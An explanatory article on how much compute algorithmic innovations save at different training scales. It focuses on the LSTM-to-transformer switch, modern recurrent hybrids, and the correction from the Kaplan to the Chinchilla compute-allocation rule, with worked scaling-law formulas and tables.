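# Scale dependence of algorithmic progress in language model training

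## How algorithmic progress is measured, and what scale dependence means

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text. To train one, a developer feeds a large body of text through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers step by step to improve its predictions. The model's quality depends on the amount of computation and on how well the training method uses it. Algorithmic progress is improvement in the training method. An algorithmic innovation lets the developer reach the same quality with less computation, and it may change the architecture, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the numbers), the training recipe or the handling of data.

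Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated from more than 200 model evaluations that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which compounds to a factor of roughly 22,000 in about a decade. This is a single figure for the whole field, but the savings from a method may depend on the size of the training run. A method that reduces computation by a factor of ten in a very small run may save a factor of ten in a very large one, or a factor of a thousand, or nothing. A saving is scale-invariant if it is the same at every size of training run, and scale-dependent if it changes with the size.

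### Training compute

The size of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Two quantities suffice for a good estimate: the number of parameters N, which are the adjustable numbers in the network, and the number of training tokens D, which are the words and word fragments of the training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the count for the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. When the network processes one token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the prediction costs about 2N operations. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, or 4N. That makes 6N per token, and for the whole run

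C ≈ 6 · N · D

The rule leaves out some smaller terms, chiefly the compute used to relate tokens to one another across a long passage, but it is still quite accurate. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares two models that shared a training budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. The rule gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for the older Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

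Training runs differ in size by a factor of up to a hundred billion, so it helps to have a reference point near each relevant power of ten. The smallest runs are the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), the most direct test so far of whether savings depend on scale. Most figures for commercial models are outside estimates, many of them by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. The figure for OpenAI's first GPT model comes from the New York Times, via Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*.

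| Order of magnitude (FLOP) | Model or experiment near it |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | The smallest runs in the trend lines of Gundlach and colleagues, on models with a few million parameters |
| 10^19 | GPT-1 (2018), 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 10^22 | The budget that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 |
| 10^24 | DeepSeek-V2, 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | Claude Opus 4, about 1.5 × 10^26 (a speculative estimate) |

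GPT-4 lies between the last two rows, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The first model that Epoch AI puts above 10^26 is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27, by the New York Times figures. Some leading models used less compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including later training stages.

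### Loss and power laws

Researchers usually measure a language model's quality by its loss, the average error of its next-token predictions on a test text. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3. Loss is only a proxy for the abilities people want from a model, such as writing working code, which can appear more abruptly than the loss falls. Most of the evidence on scale dependence concerns loss because it changes smoothly and researchers can measure it at any scale.

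Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Doubling the compute then multiplies the loss by 2^(-0.05), a cut of some 3.4 per cent, and halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much compute, about a millionfold. Their formula runs towards zero, although they pointed out that real losses must level off before that. Hoffmann and colleagues put the levelling off into the formula. They wrote the loss as a constant E, plus a term that shrinks as the model grows, plus a term that shrinks as the training data grow. The constant is the irreducible loss: text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get below it. A run is compute-optimal if it divides its compute between model size and data in the way that gives the lowest loss. Along the line of compute-optimal runs the two shrinking terms merge into one, and the loss depends on compute alone:

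L = E + A · C^(-a)

Here A sets the overall level of the reducible part of the loss, L − E, and the scaling exponent a determines how fast that part falls as compute grows. Plotted against C on logarithmic axes, L − E is a straight line with steepness a. E is a property of the text and how it is split into tokens, so it should be the same for every method tested on the same data. Gundlach and colleagues set E at 1.9 for their web text, and the other fits they list for similar data range from 1.68 to 2.01.

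### The compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures an innovation by its compute-equivalent gain. This is the compute the old method would need to match the new method's performance, divided by the compute used to train with the new method. If the old method needs five times as much compute, the gain is 5. The old method is the reference algorithm, and the gain is defined only relative to it. Multiplying a developer's actual compute by the gain gives the effective compute, which is the amount the developer would have needed for the same performance without the innovation.

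Davidson and colleagues computed each gain at the scale of the original experiments and did not address how it might change with scale. Ho and colleagues assumed in their main statistical model that the effective size of models and datasets grows by the same percentage each year for training runs of every size. They also tried versions in which the scaling exponents differ or change over time. Those versions predicted held-out data almost as well as the main one, which suggests that historical records of this kind can hardly settle whether progress depends on scale.

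Gundlach and colleagues replace the single number with a function. Let C be the compute that the old method uses. The gain f(C) is defined so that the new method reaches the same loss with compute C / f(C). If both methods follow power laws with the same irreducible loss, the function comes out in a few lines. Write C_new for what the new method needs. Equal loss means

A_old · C^(-a_old) = A_new · C_new^(-a_new)

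since E cancels. Solving for C_new gives

C_new = (A_new / A_old)^(1/a_new) · C^(a_old/a_new)

and dividing C by this gives

f(C) = (A_old / A_new)^(1/a_new) · C^(1 − a_old/a_new)

The last exponent determines whether the gain depends on C. If the two scaling exponents are equal, the last exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every C. The two methods are then parallel lines on the logarithmic plot, separated by a constant horizontal distance. That distance can be large even when the difference in loss is small. With both exponents at 0.1, for example, an innovation that lowers the reducible loss by 7 per cent is worth a doubling of compute.

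If the new method has the larger exponent, its line is steeper and the gain grows with C. In an invented example where the old method has A = 40 and a = 0.075, and the new one has A = 100 and a = 0.1, a_old/a_new is 0.75 and the gain is about 0.0001 · C^0.25. The gain therefore rises tenfold for every ten-thousandfold increase in compute.

| Compute of the old method (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Compute of the new method for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
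|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.52 | about 10^16 | 1 |
| 10^20 | 1.26 | about 10^19 | 10 |
| 10^24 | 0.63 | about 10^22 | 100 |

A researcher comparing these methods would correctly find no difference at 10^16 FLOP and a hundredfold saving in compute at 10^24 FLOP.

The formula creates two practical difficulties. First, a reported gain has to specify which method's compute it refers to. The table starts from the old method's budget, as f(C) does, while the recipe of Davidson and colleagues starts from the new method's. If the new method gets 10^24 FLOP, the old method needs about 5 × 10^26 to match it, a gain of nearly 500 where the table has 100. The two conventions agree if the gain is scale-invariant. Second, errors of a few thousandths in an exponent would be barely visible in small experiments but change the extrapolated gain for large runs several times over. For example, if the methods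 still tie at 10^16 FLOP but the old exponent is really 0.07 instead of 0.075, the gain at 10^24 is about 250 instead of 100. If the exponent is 0.08, the gain is about 40.

### Other shapes

Gains can also shrink with scale, when the new method starts out ahead but has the flatter line. Ho and colleagues suspect that some tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) and particular training settings may lose their value as models grow. Filtering the training text may be another case. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering helps at small compute budgets but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. By that point the gain has fallen below 1, meaning that training with filtering takes more compute to reach the same performance than training without it.

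A new method can also be worse than the old one in small runs and better in large ones, as in the invented pair above. Their lines cross near 8 × 10^15 FLOP, and if the old method has only 10^12 FLOP, the new one needs about ten times as much to match it. The transformer may be a real example. Ho and colleagues mention that the LSTM, a network design that was standard before the transformer, can be more efficient at small scales.

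The gain cannot be calculated if one of the methods never reaches the target loss. For example, a recipe might fix the model at 100 million parameters and spend all further compute on more text. The model-size term in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues then stops shrinking, and with the coefficients that Gundlach and colleagues take from that work, the loss cannot fall below about 2.46. If this recipe is the reference algorithm and the new method reaches 2.4, no amount of extra compute would let the reference match it, and the gain can be called infinite or undefined. Experimenters therefore have to pick a target that every variant can reach. In their tests of single components, Gundlach and colleagues used a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all their variants attained. A model with that loss is very poor by present standards, so the resulting gains describe small runs and can be applied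 to large ones only if there is separate evidence that the lines are parallel.

The gain also does not have to be a simple power of C. It can fall and then rise, as it does for one change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. Epoch AI adds that the lines themselves may bend at higher compute. A steeper slope between 10^16 and 10^18 FLOP is some evidence about what happens at 10^24 FLOP, but nobody has run the old method at that scale.

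### Who profits

How an innovation's gain varies with scale determines who benefits once the innovation is public. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, by which a given performance becomes affordable to more developers, from a performance effect, by which each developer gets more out of the same spending. In their basic model, everyone shares in the improvement. They also discuss unequal shares, which they attribute to secrecy and custom hardware. Scale dependence is another cause, and it remains after the method is published.

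If a small developer with 10^20 FLOP and a large one with 10^24 both adopt an innovation with a scale-invariant gain of 10, each can do what used to take ten times its compute budget, and the large developer still has ten thousand times the effective compute of the small one. With the hypothetical steeper method, the small developer gains a factor of about 23 and the large one nearly 500. Measured in terms of the old method, the ratio between them widens from ten thousand to more than two hundred thousand, so the small developer falls further behind even though its own effective compute has grown.

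The same arithmetic applies to a developer whose training runs are legally capped. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap the compute of any single training run at 10^24 FLOP. According to the proposal's text, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If that rate applied equally to runs at the cap, then after five years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, and the cap would have lost most of its effect. If instead much of the measured rate reflects gains that grow with the size of the run, capped developers would improve more slowly than threefold a year, and the cap would remain effective for longer.

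## From LSTMs to transformers

The strongest candidate for a scale-dependent gain is the switch from the LSTM (long short-term memory network) to the transformer. The LSTM dates from 1997 and was still the standard design for language models in 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer. Within a few years, the transformer had replaced it almost everywhere. The two designs differ in how they store the earlier part of a text.

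### Two ways of reading a text

An LSTM processes one token at a time. Between tokens it carries forward two lists of numbers, a memory c and an output h, and each new token changes both:

c_new = f · c_old + i · g

h_new = o · tanh(c_new)

Here g is the candidate new content, and f, i and o are gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token and the previous output. The forget gate f sets how much of each old memory entry is kept, the input gate i sets how much new content is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory passes into the output. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Both lists have a fixed length, so all the information about the earlier text has to fit into the same few hundred or few thousand numbers, however long that text is.

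Each layer of a transformer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, the layer multiplies the token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to that point, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. This operation is called attention. If a name appeared 800 tokens ago, its key is still stored unaltered, and a single comparison can find it. In an LSTM, the name would have to remain in the memory through 800 updates.

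An LSTM's memory grows more slowly than its parameter count. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, count about 8u² parameters in an LSTM layer with u units. The two lists that make up the layer's memory hold only 2u numbers in total, so quadrupling the parameters only doubles the memory. Merrill, Li and colleagues note in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) that recurrent networks, the step-by-step designs that include the LSTM, have trouble with copying and recall for this reason. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) measured the limit in a simplified version of Mamba, a modern recurrent design. Accuracy in looking up earlier items depended only on the total memory across layers, so one layer with 12 memory entries did as well as four layers with 3 each.

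This suggests why the transformer's advantage might grow with scale. A very small model learns little beyond common words and short phrases, which it can predict from the last few tokens, so a fixed-size memory barely hurts it. Once a larger model has learned these short patterns, more of its remaining errors depend on things mentioned further back, where the LSTM is at a disadvantage.

Kaplan and colleagues found early evidence for this in 2020. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, in passages of 1,024 tokens, and compared models with equal numbers of parameters. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well. As a passage went on, predictions also improved faster in larger transformers than in smaller ones. Because the comparison matched models by parameters, it doesn't give a compute-equivalent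 gain.

Attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so its compute grows with the square of the passage length, while an LSTM's grows only in proportion to the length. But a transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which suits modern chips much better than the LSTM's need to finish one token before starting the next. FLOP counts include the extra compute for attention but not the benefit of parallel processing, so gains measured in FLOP understate the transformer's value to a developer with many chips and limited time.

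### The scaling experiment

Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs and transformers in terms of compute. They trained both on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, cut into sequences of 128 tokens. The LSTMs had from 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and the transformers from 1.6 to 29 million. All models used the same tokenizer and validation text. Together, the final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs, which Nvidia introduced in 2017.

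The LSTM followed a strong recipe from just before the transformer. The main change was to remove dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent it from memorising a small dataset. On web-scale text, dropout raised the LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5 in a trial with 64 units. The experimenters kept the recipe's single layer. In a separate check, two-layer LSTMs did worse at every scale and had a smaller scaling exponent.

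The researchers tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, separately for each family. At each of eleven network widths, they tried eight learning rates in short trial runs and estimated the best one, then fitted a curve to predict the rate for every other size. Each final run used 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual compute-optimal ratio, so that no run would stop before reaching its most efficient point. They then took the lowest loss at each level of compute, subtracted the irreducible loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the results.

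| Family | Scaling exponent a | Coefficient A | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 | 39.7 | 0.980 |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 0.089 | 74.9 | 0.998 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 0.999 |

The LSTM has an exponent of 0.067 and the modern transformer has one of 0.093, so to halve its reducible loss, the LSTM needs about 31,000 times as much compute and the modern transformer about 1,700 times as much. The transformer with 2017-style components already has an exponent of 0.089, so later changes to the transformer account for little of the gap.

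### The gain at each scale

The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 (a total loss of 5.3) and 29 at a reducible loss of 2.5. Extrapolated to 2017 training budgets, the gain was about 77.

The general formula for the gain extends the series. With the constants in the table it becomes

f(C) = (39.7 / 86.2)^(1/0.093) · C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00024 · C^0.28

where C is the compute of the LSTM. The gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Measured from the transformer's compute instead, the gain is larger.

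| Compute (FLOP) | Gain if the LSTM has this compute | Gain if the transformer has this compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 | 15 |
| 10^18 | 26 | 90 |
| 10^20 | 94 | 540 |
| 10^22 | 340 | 3,200 |

The published constants are rounded, so these figures are approximate. At the 3.4 threshold, for instance, the rounded constants give a gain of 6.8, while Gundlach and colleagues report 7.9.

The last column is the one to compare with the paper's headline figure, a total gain of 3,360 at the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The rounded constants give about 3,600 at that budget. The total covers all the differences between the LSTM and a modern transformer, including later refinements to the transformer. Without those refinements, the gain is smaller but of the same order. For example, the 340 in the middle column falls to about 220 with the 2017-style transformer.

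The two lines cross near 10^13 FLOP, far below the compute used in any run in the experiment. The transformer was ahead throughout the measured range, so these data do not show that the LSTM is better at any scale.

### Weak points of the extrapolation

With 40 tokens per parameter, the largest LSTM run took about 10^17 FLOP and the largest transformer run about twice that. The figures for 10^22 FLOP therefore extrapolate the transformer's line by almost five orders of magnitude. They extrapolate the LSTM's line by more than eight, because an LSTM would need about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10^22, which is more than the estimated compute of GPT-4. Even the 29-fold gain at the 2.5 threshold seems to rest on a modest extrapolation, since the fitted line implies that the LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach it.

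At such distances, the estimated gain depends almost entirely on the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by widening and narrowing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 per cent. When they pivoted the line at 10^16 FLOP, so that it still passed through the loss measured there, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the coefficient fixed instead, the gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this test is less informative because it also changes the predicted losses inside the measured range. The choice of irreducible loss mattered much less.

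The statistical error on the LSTM exponent is about 0.001. If the line is pivoted at 10^16 FLOP, an error of that size moves the rounded total from 3,600 to about 2,600 or 5,000, which would be acceptable for an extrapolation of this length. The 25 per cent test is a more realistic guide, because a confidence interval is valid only if the line stays straight and every model was as good as it could be. Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning, data and the irreducible loss to matter more than the fitting.

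The LSTM's line may not stay straight at larger sizes. The largest LSTM had 384 units and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its embedding table (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers) held about 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters. That left only 1.2 million for the recurrent part, which processes the text. In the largest transformer, more than half of the parameters were outside the table. As an LSTM grows, its recurrent part grows faster than its table, so the table would hold a much smaller share of the parameters at large sizes. This could make the slope steeper or flatter, and runs of this size are too small to show which.

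At 128 tokens, an eighth of the length that Kaplan and colleagues used, the sequences limit both the transformer's main advantage and its main drawback, since attention has little distant text to draw on but also adds little computation. Longer sequences would probably widen the gap in prediction and increase the compute that attention needs. Transformers can follow a power law even on short sequences. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) recovered the familiar scaling behaviour with two-layer transformers and contexts of 100 tokens. Its compute exponent was 0.212, more than twice that of Gundlach and colleagues, but because data and fitting methods vary between studies, only differences between exponents within a study mean much.

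The training recipe put the LSTM at a disadvantage by tracing each error back through at most 32 tokens, whereas the transformer learned from connections across all 128. The LSTM could still carry information further than 32 tokens, but training did not directly reward it for doing so.

The LSTM may also have been undertuned in other ways. Developers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate carefully but took most other settings from a recipe for smaller datasets, and they concede that extensive searches at every size might give the LSTM a better slope. If bad settings hurt large LSTMs more than small ones, tuning explains part of the measured gap in exponents. The transformer's fitted exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 from an independent study, which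 is some reassurance about the method but doesn't show whether the LSTM was tuned well.

### Whether architecture changes the exponent

The result goes against an older generalisation. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used roughly 50 years of GPU time to train networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on datasets of increasing size. Better architectures lowered the error but did not change the exponent. The word-level language models all had an exponent of about 0.066, though they included both LSTMs with two and four layers and recurrent highway networks, which update their memory quite differently. In speech recognition, a recurrent model and a model with an attention-based decoder shared an exponent of 0.299. If this held in general, a researcher could compare architectures on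 small datasets and expect the same relative gains on large ones.

The study is limited as evidence about transformers because it tested none. Every language model in it was recurrent, and even the attention-based speech model used LSTM layers to read its input. The study's exponents also describe how error falls with the amount of data, with model size adjusted to fit, rather than how it falls with compute. Two designs with the same data exponent can have different compute exponents if one needs its size to grow faster. The study's two-layer and four-layer LSTMs had equal data exponents, but their best sizes grew as the 0.69 and 0.78 powers of the data, respectively. If compute is proportional to size times data, their compute exponents are about 0.039 and 0.037, a tiny difference.

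Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, came closer to the relevant comparison. They trained translation models of about 300 million parameters on up to 512 million sentence pairs. One was a full transformer, and another used a transformer to read the source sentence and an LSTM to write the translation. A single data exponent of 0.285 fitted both. The fitted constants imply that, where data was the limiting factor, the hybrid needed about 8 per cent more data to match the transformer, regardless of dataset size. But half of the hybrid was still a transformer, and translation works on single sentences, where a long memory helps little. Bansal and colleagues also wrote that they did not know whether the finding would hold for very different classes of architecture, and LSTMs and transformers are about as different as successful language models have been.

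Droppo and Elibol found evidence for the other side by comparing the two designs directly and measuring how loss scaled with compute. Their models predicted the next fractions of a second of speech in a 23,000-hour collection of recorded voice commands. The LSTM's exponent was 0.167 and the transformer's was 0.197. Both curves levelled off at the same irreducible loss of 0.306, as expected if that loss is a property of the data. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but they projected that the transformer would eventually become more efficient if the trends continued.

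The speech result is the best independent support for Gundlach and colleagues because it agrees with them on the direction of the effect, though it suggests a smaller one. The gain's growth depends on the ratio of the exponents. With speech exponents of 0.167 and 0.197, the gain grows about 1.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, compared with 1.9-fold in the text experiment. If the text gain started from 7 at 10^16 FLOP and grew at the speech rate, it would be about 58 at 10^22 FLOP, a sixth of the 340 in the table. Speech is a different kind of data and the loss was a different measure, so 58 is no better founded than 340 as an estimate for text, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on a single pair of slopes.

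Historical data give the idea little support. In the data of Ho and colleagues, a statistical model that allowed for both constant savings and changing exponents attributed most of the improvement to constant savings. However, that model lets the exponents change only gradually, so it would have difficulty detecting a single jump in 2017 followed by little change, particularly because few developers trained large LSTMs after that year.

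The studies that found constant exponents thus never tested fully replacing an LSTM with a transformer. The two studies that did test this found that the exponents differed. Both used small models and the classical LSTM. It is fairly likely that the transformer's gain over that LSTM grows with scale, but how fast is much less certain.

### Modern recurrent models

It is also unclear whether recurrence itself causes the flat slope. Since about 2021, researchers have revived recurrent networks with designs that avoid the LSTM's worst handicaps. These networks can process a training passage in parallel, and many store a matrix of numbers instead of the LSTM's list. Each recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, stores about 550,000 numbers, while the largest LSTM of Gundlach and colleagues stored 768. An ordinary attention layer in the comparable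 transformer would store 268 million for a passage of 32,000 tokens.

With memories of this kind, recurrent models compete with transformers at scales where the extrapolated LSTM is far behind. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared a standard transformer with xLSTM, a redesign of the LSTM by a team that includes Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors. Their 672 training runs used between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every budget, up to and beyond 10^22 FLOP, where the classical LSTM would supposedly need thousands of times more compute than a transformer.

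Beck and colleagues attribute the difference to how much compute each design needs. When each model is the best size for its compute budget, transformers and xLSTMs of equal size reach about the same loss. But recurrence takes less compute than attention on the 8,192-token passages used in the main experiments, so the same budget can train a larger xLSTM. The saving should therefore depend on passage length. When they increased the length from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best transformer for a given budget became markedly smaller, while the best xLSTM hardly changed in size.

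Bae, Acun and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, found a similar balance for Mamba. When both models had about a billion parameters and were trained with 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP each, Mamba reached a loss of 2.736 and the transformer 2.750. Mamba's fixed memory was still a disadvantage, but this was not visible in the average loss. After further training on summarising long government reports, the transformer scored 20.6 and Mamba 13.1. A compute-equivalent gain based on loss can miss a difference that matters to users, and the same may be true of the original comparison with LSTMs.

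Many developers now combine the two kinds of layer. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, the best hybrid reached 2.709 on the same budget. Merrill and colleagues replaced three out of every four attention layers in an existing transformer with recurrent ones and trained the resulting hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched the original's loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens, a gain of about 1.5 times. In their fits, both designs have the same exponents, about 0.22, but the hybrid has a smaller coefficient on the data term (83.7 against 94.9). This means the hybrid saves data by the same factor at every scale, although they describe it as scaling more efficiently.

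Other comparisons also show little change in slope:

- *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) fitted seven designs and found that the loss curves of the hybrids closely overlapped with that of full attention. On a measure of long-context prediction the hybrids differed widely after little training, and the differences shrank as training went on.
- *Every Attention Matters* (2025) found hybrids ahead of a pure transformer along the whole fitted curve. Designs with seven recurrent-style layers for each attention layer did well at high budgets.
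- *Complex KDA* (2026) reported that recurrent and hybrid models lost some of their advantage when small models trained on far more text than is compute-optimal. The fitted exponents differed somewhat but did not clearly reflect this decline.

So recurrence alone does not cause a flat slope. The classical LSTM's small, list-shaped memory may do so, but parts of the model unrelated to memory may also affect the slope. The xLSTM has many layers and alternates recurrent layers with feed-forward layers (which process each token separately), much as a transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers. The LSTM of Gundlach and colleagues had one layer and no feed-forward part. Droppo and Elibol gave their LSTM several layers, with the normalisation and shortcut connections that transformers also use, and found an LSTM exponent closer to the transformer's (85 per cent of it, against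 72 per cent in the text experiment). Testing an LSTM that keeps the classical memory but otherwise follows a transformer's design, on text and over several orders of magnitude of scale, would help to separate the two explanations.

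## Dividing compute between model size and data

The gain from an algorithmic improvement can also grow with scale when the architecture stays the same. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a large model trained on little text and a smaller one trained on more. Switching from the rule researchers published for this choice in 2020 to a different one published in 2022 saves almost no compute in fairly small runs but a lot in very large ones.

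### Two rules

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the optimal model size grows as the 0.73 power of compute, and the amount of training text only as the 0.27 power. With ten times the compute, a developer would therefore train a model about five times as large on about twice as much text. Large models learn more from each token, so it seemed best to train a very large model and stop long before its loss levelled off.

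"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" notes that this trend cannot continue indefinitely, because the amount of training text grows so slowly with compute that, at some budget, the predicted loss falls below what the paper's own results allow for that amount of text. The paper estimates that this happens near 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and expects its formulas to fail there or earlier.

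Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and varied the model size within each. Finally, they fitted their loss formula to all the runs and solved it for the best split. Written out, the formula is

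L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The three methods found that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, respectively. Model size and training text should therefore grow at about the same rate, so a fourfold increase in compute should double both. Chinchilla, the model built to test this, was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives 20 as the rule of thumb.

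In a test at 10^21 FLOP, a model of 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size the newer rule predicts, reached a lower loss than one of 4.7 billion, the size the older rule gives. Chinchilla correctly answered 67.6 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher, which used the same training compute. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer, so the split between model size and data may not explain the whole difference.

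### Why the first study went wrong

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the older result and then removed its suspected errors one at a time. On one of their two web datasets, the exponent for model size fell as follows.

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 study | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
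| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size, learning rate and one optimizer setting for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal numbers into a prediction over the whole vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it and the embedding table out of their compute count because their trends looked cleaner that way. Leaving out the last layer misses about 10 per cent of the compute in the larger models that Porian and colleagues trained, but about 90 per cent in the smallest. As models grow, the counted compute grows faster than the total, so the best model size seems to rise more steeply with compute than it does.

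The warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises to its full value. In the 2020 study it lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Many small models should have finished training by then, but they had to continue past the warmup. This made small models seem to need a lot of text and large ones little by comparison. The batches were also too big for small models, which got only a few hundred updates in a compute-optimal run.

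Kaplan and colleagues corrected for the batch problem, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they kept their tuned settings but restored the other two errors, so those two errors are enough to explain the published rule. Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule instead, but it barely affects the exponent.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. They used the Chinchilla loss formula to simulate training curves for models of the sizes used in 2020, then analysed the curves without counting embedding parameters. This alone produced an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on the constants. Five real models of up to 4.6 million parameters gave 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings. Porian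 and colleagues used roughly a thousand times as much compute and observed the effect of warmup directly, so a combination of errors seems the better explanation.

All these errors shrink as runs get larger. In a large run, the last layer uses a tiny part of the compute and 3,000 steps is a short warmup. In experiments by Porian and colleagues, shortening the warmup and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 in the smallest runs and by very little in the largest. But the rule derived from the distorted small runs misallocates compute when it is applied to large ones.

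### The gain at each scale

Gundlach and colleagues calculated this damage. They took the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues as true, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and wrote the Kaplan rule as

N = 3.6 × 10^-6 · C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27

Putting these two values into the loss formula gives the loss of a developer who follows the Kaplan rule with compute C. A developer who divides compute in the best way reaches a loss L with

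C_best = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

The gain is C divided by C_best, which comes to

M(C) = 1.85 × 10^-20 · C · (28,738 / C^0.2482 + 20.34 / C^0.0756)^6.512

The first term in the brackets is the error due to limited model size, and the second is the error due to limited text. C is the old method's compute, as in f(C) earlier. The last column of the table shows the same calculation with the refitted constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024).

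| Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter under the Kaplan rule | Gain M(C) | Gain with refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 560 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 10^18 | 67 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10^20 | 8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 10^23 | 0.3 | 7 | 3.9 |
| 10^24 | 0.1 | 18 | 7.8 |

With the original constants, the two rules coincide near 6 × 10^18 FLOP, where the gain is 1. A developer following the Kaplan rule trains a model that is too small below that point and too large above it. At 10^24 FLOP, the developer would train a model with 1.2 trillion parameters on 140 billion tokens. The model-size term would contribute 0.03 to the loss and the text term 0.31, so nearly all the avoidable error would come from too little text. A model with 11 billion parameters trained on 840 billion tokens would reach the same loss with 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

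Gundlach and colleagues also offer a simple power law for large budgets, but it omits the model-size term and still gives about 3 instead of 7 at 10^23 FLOP.

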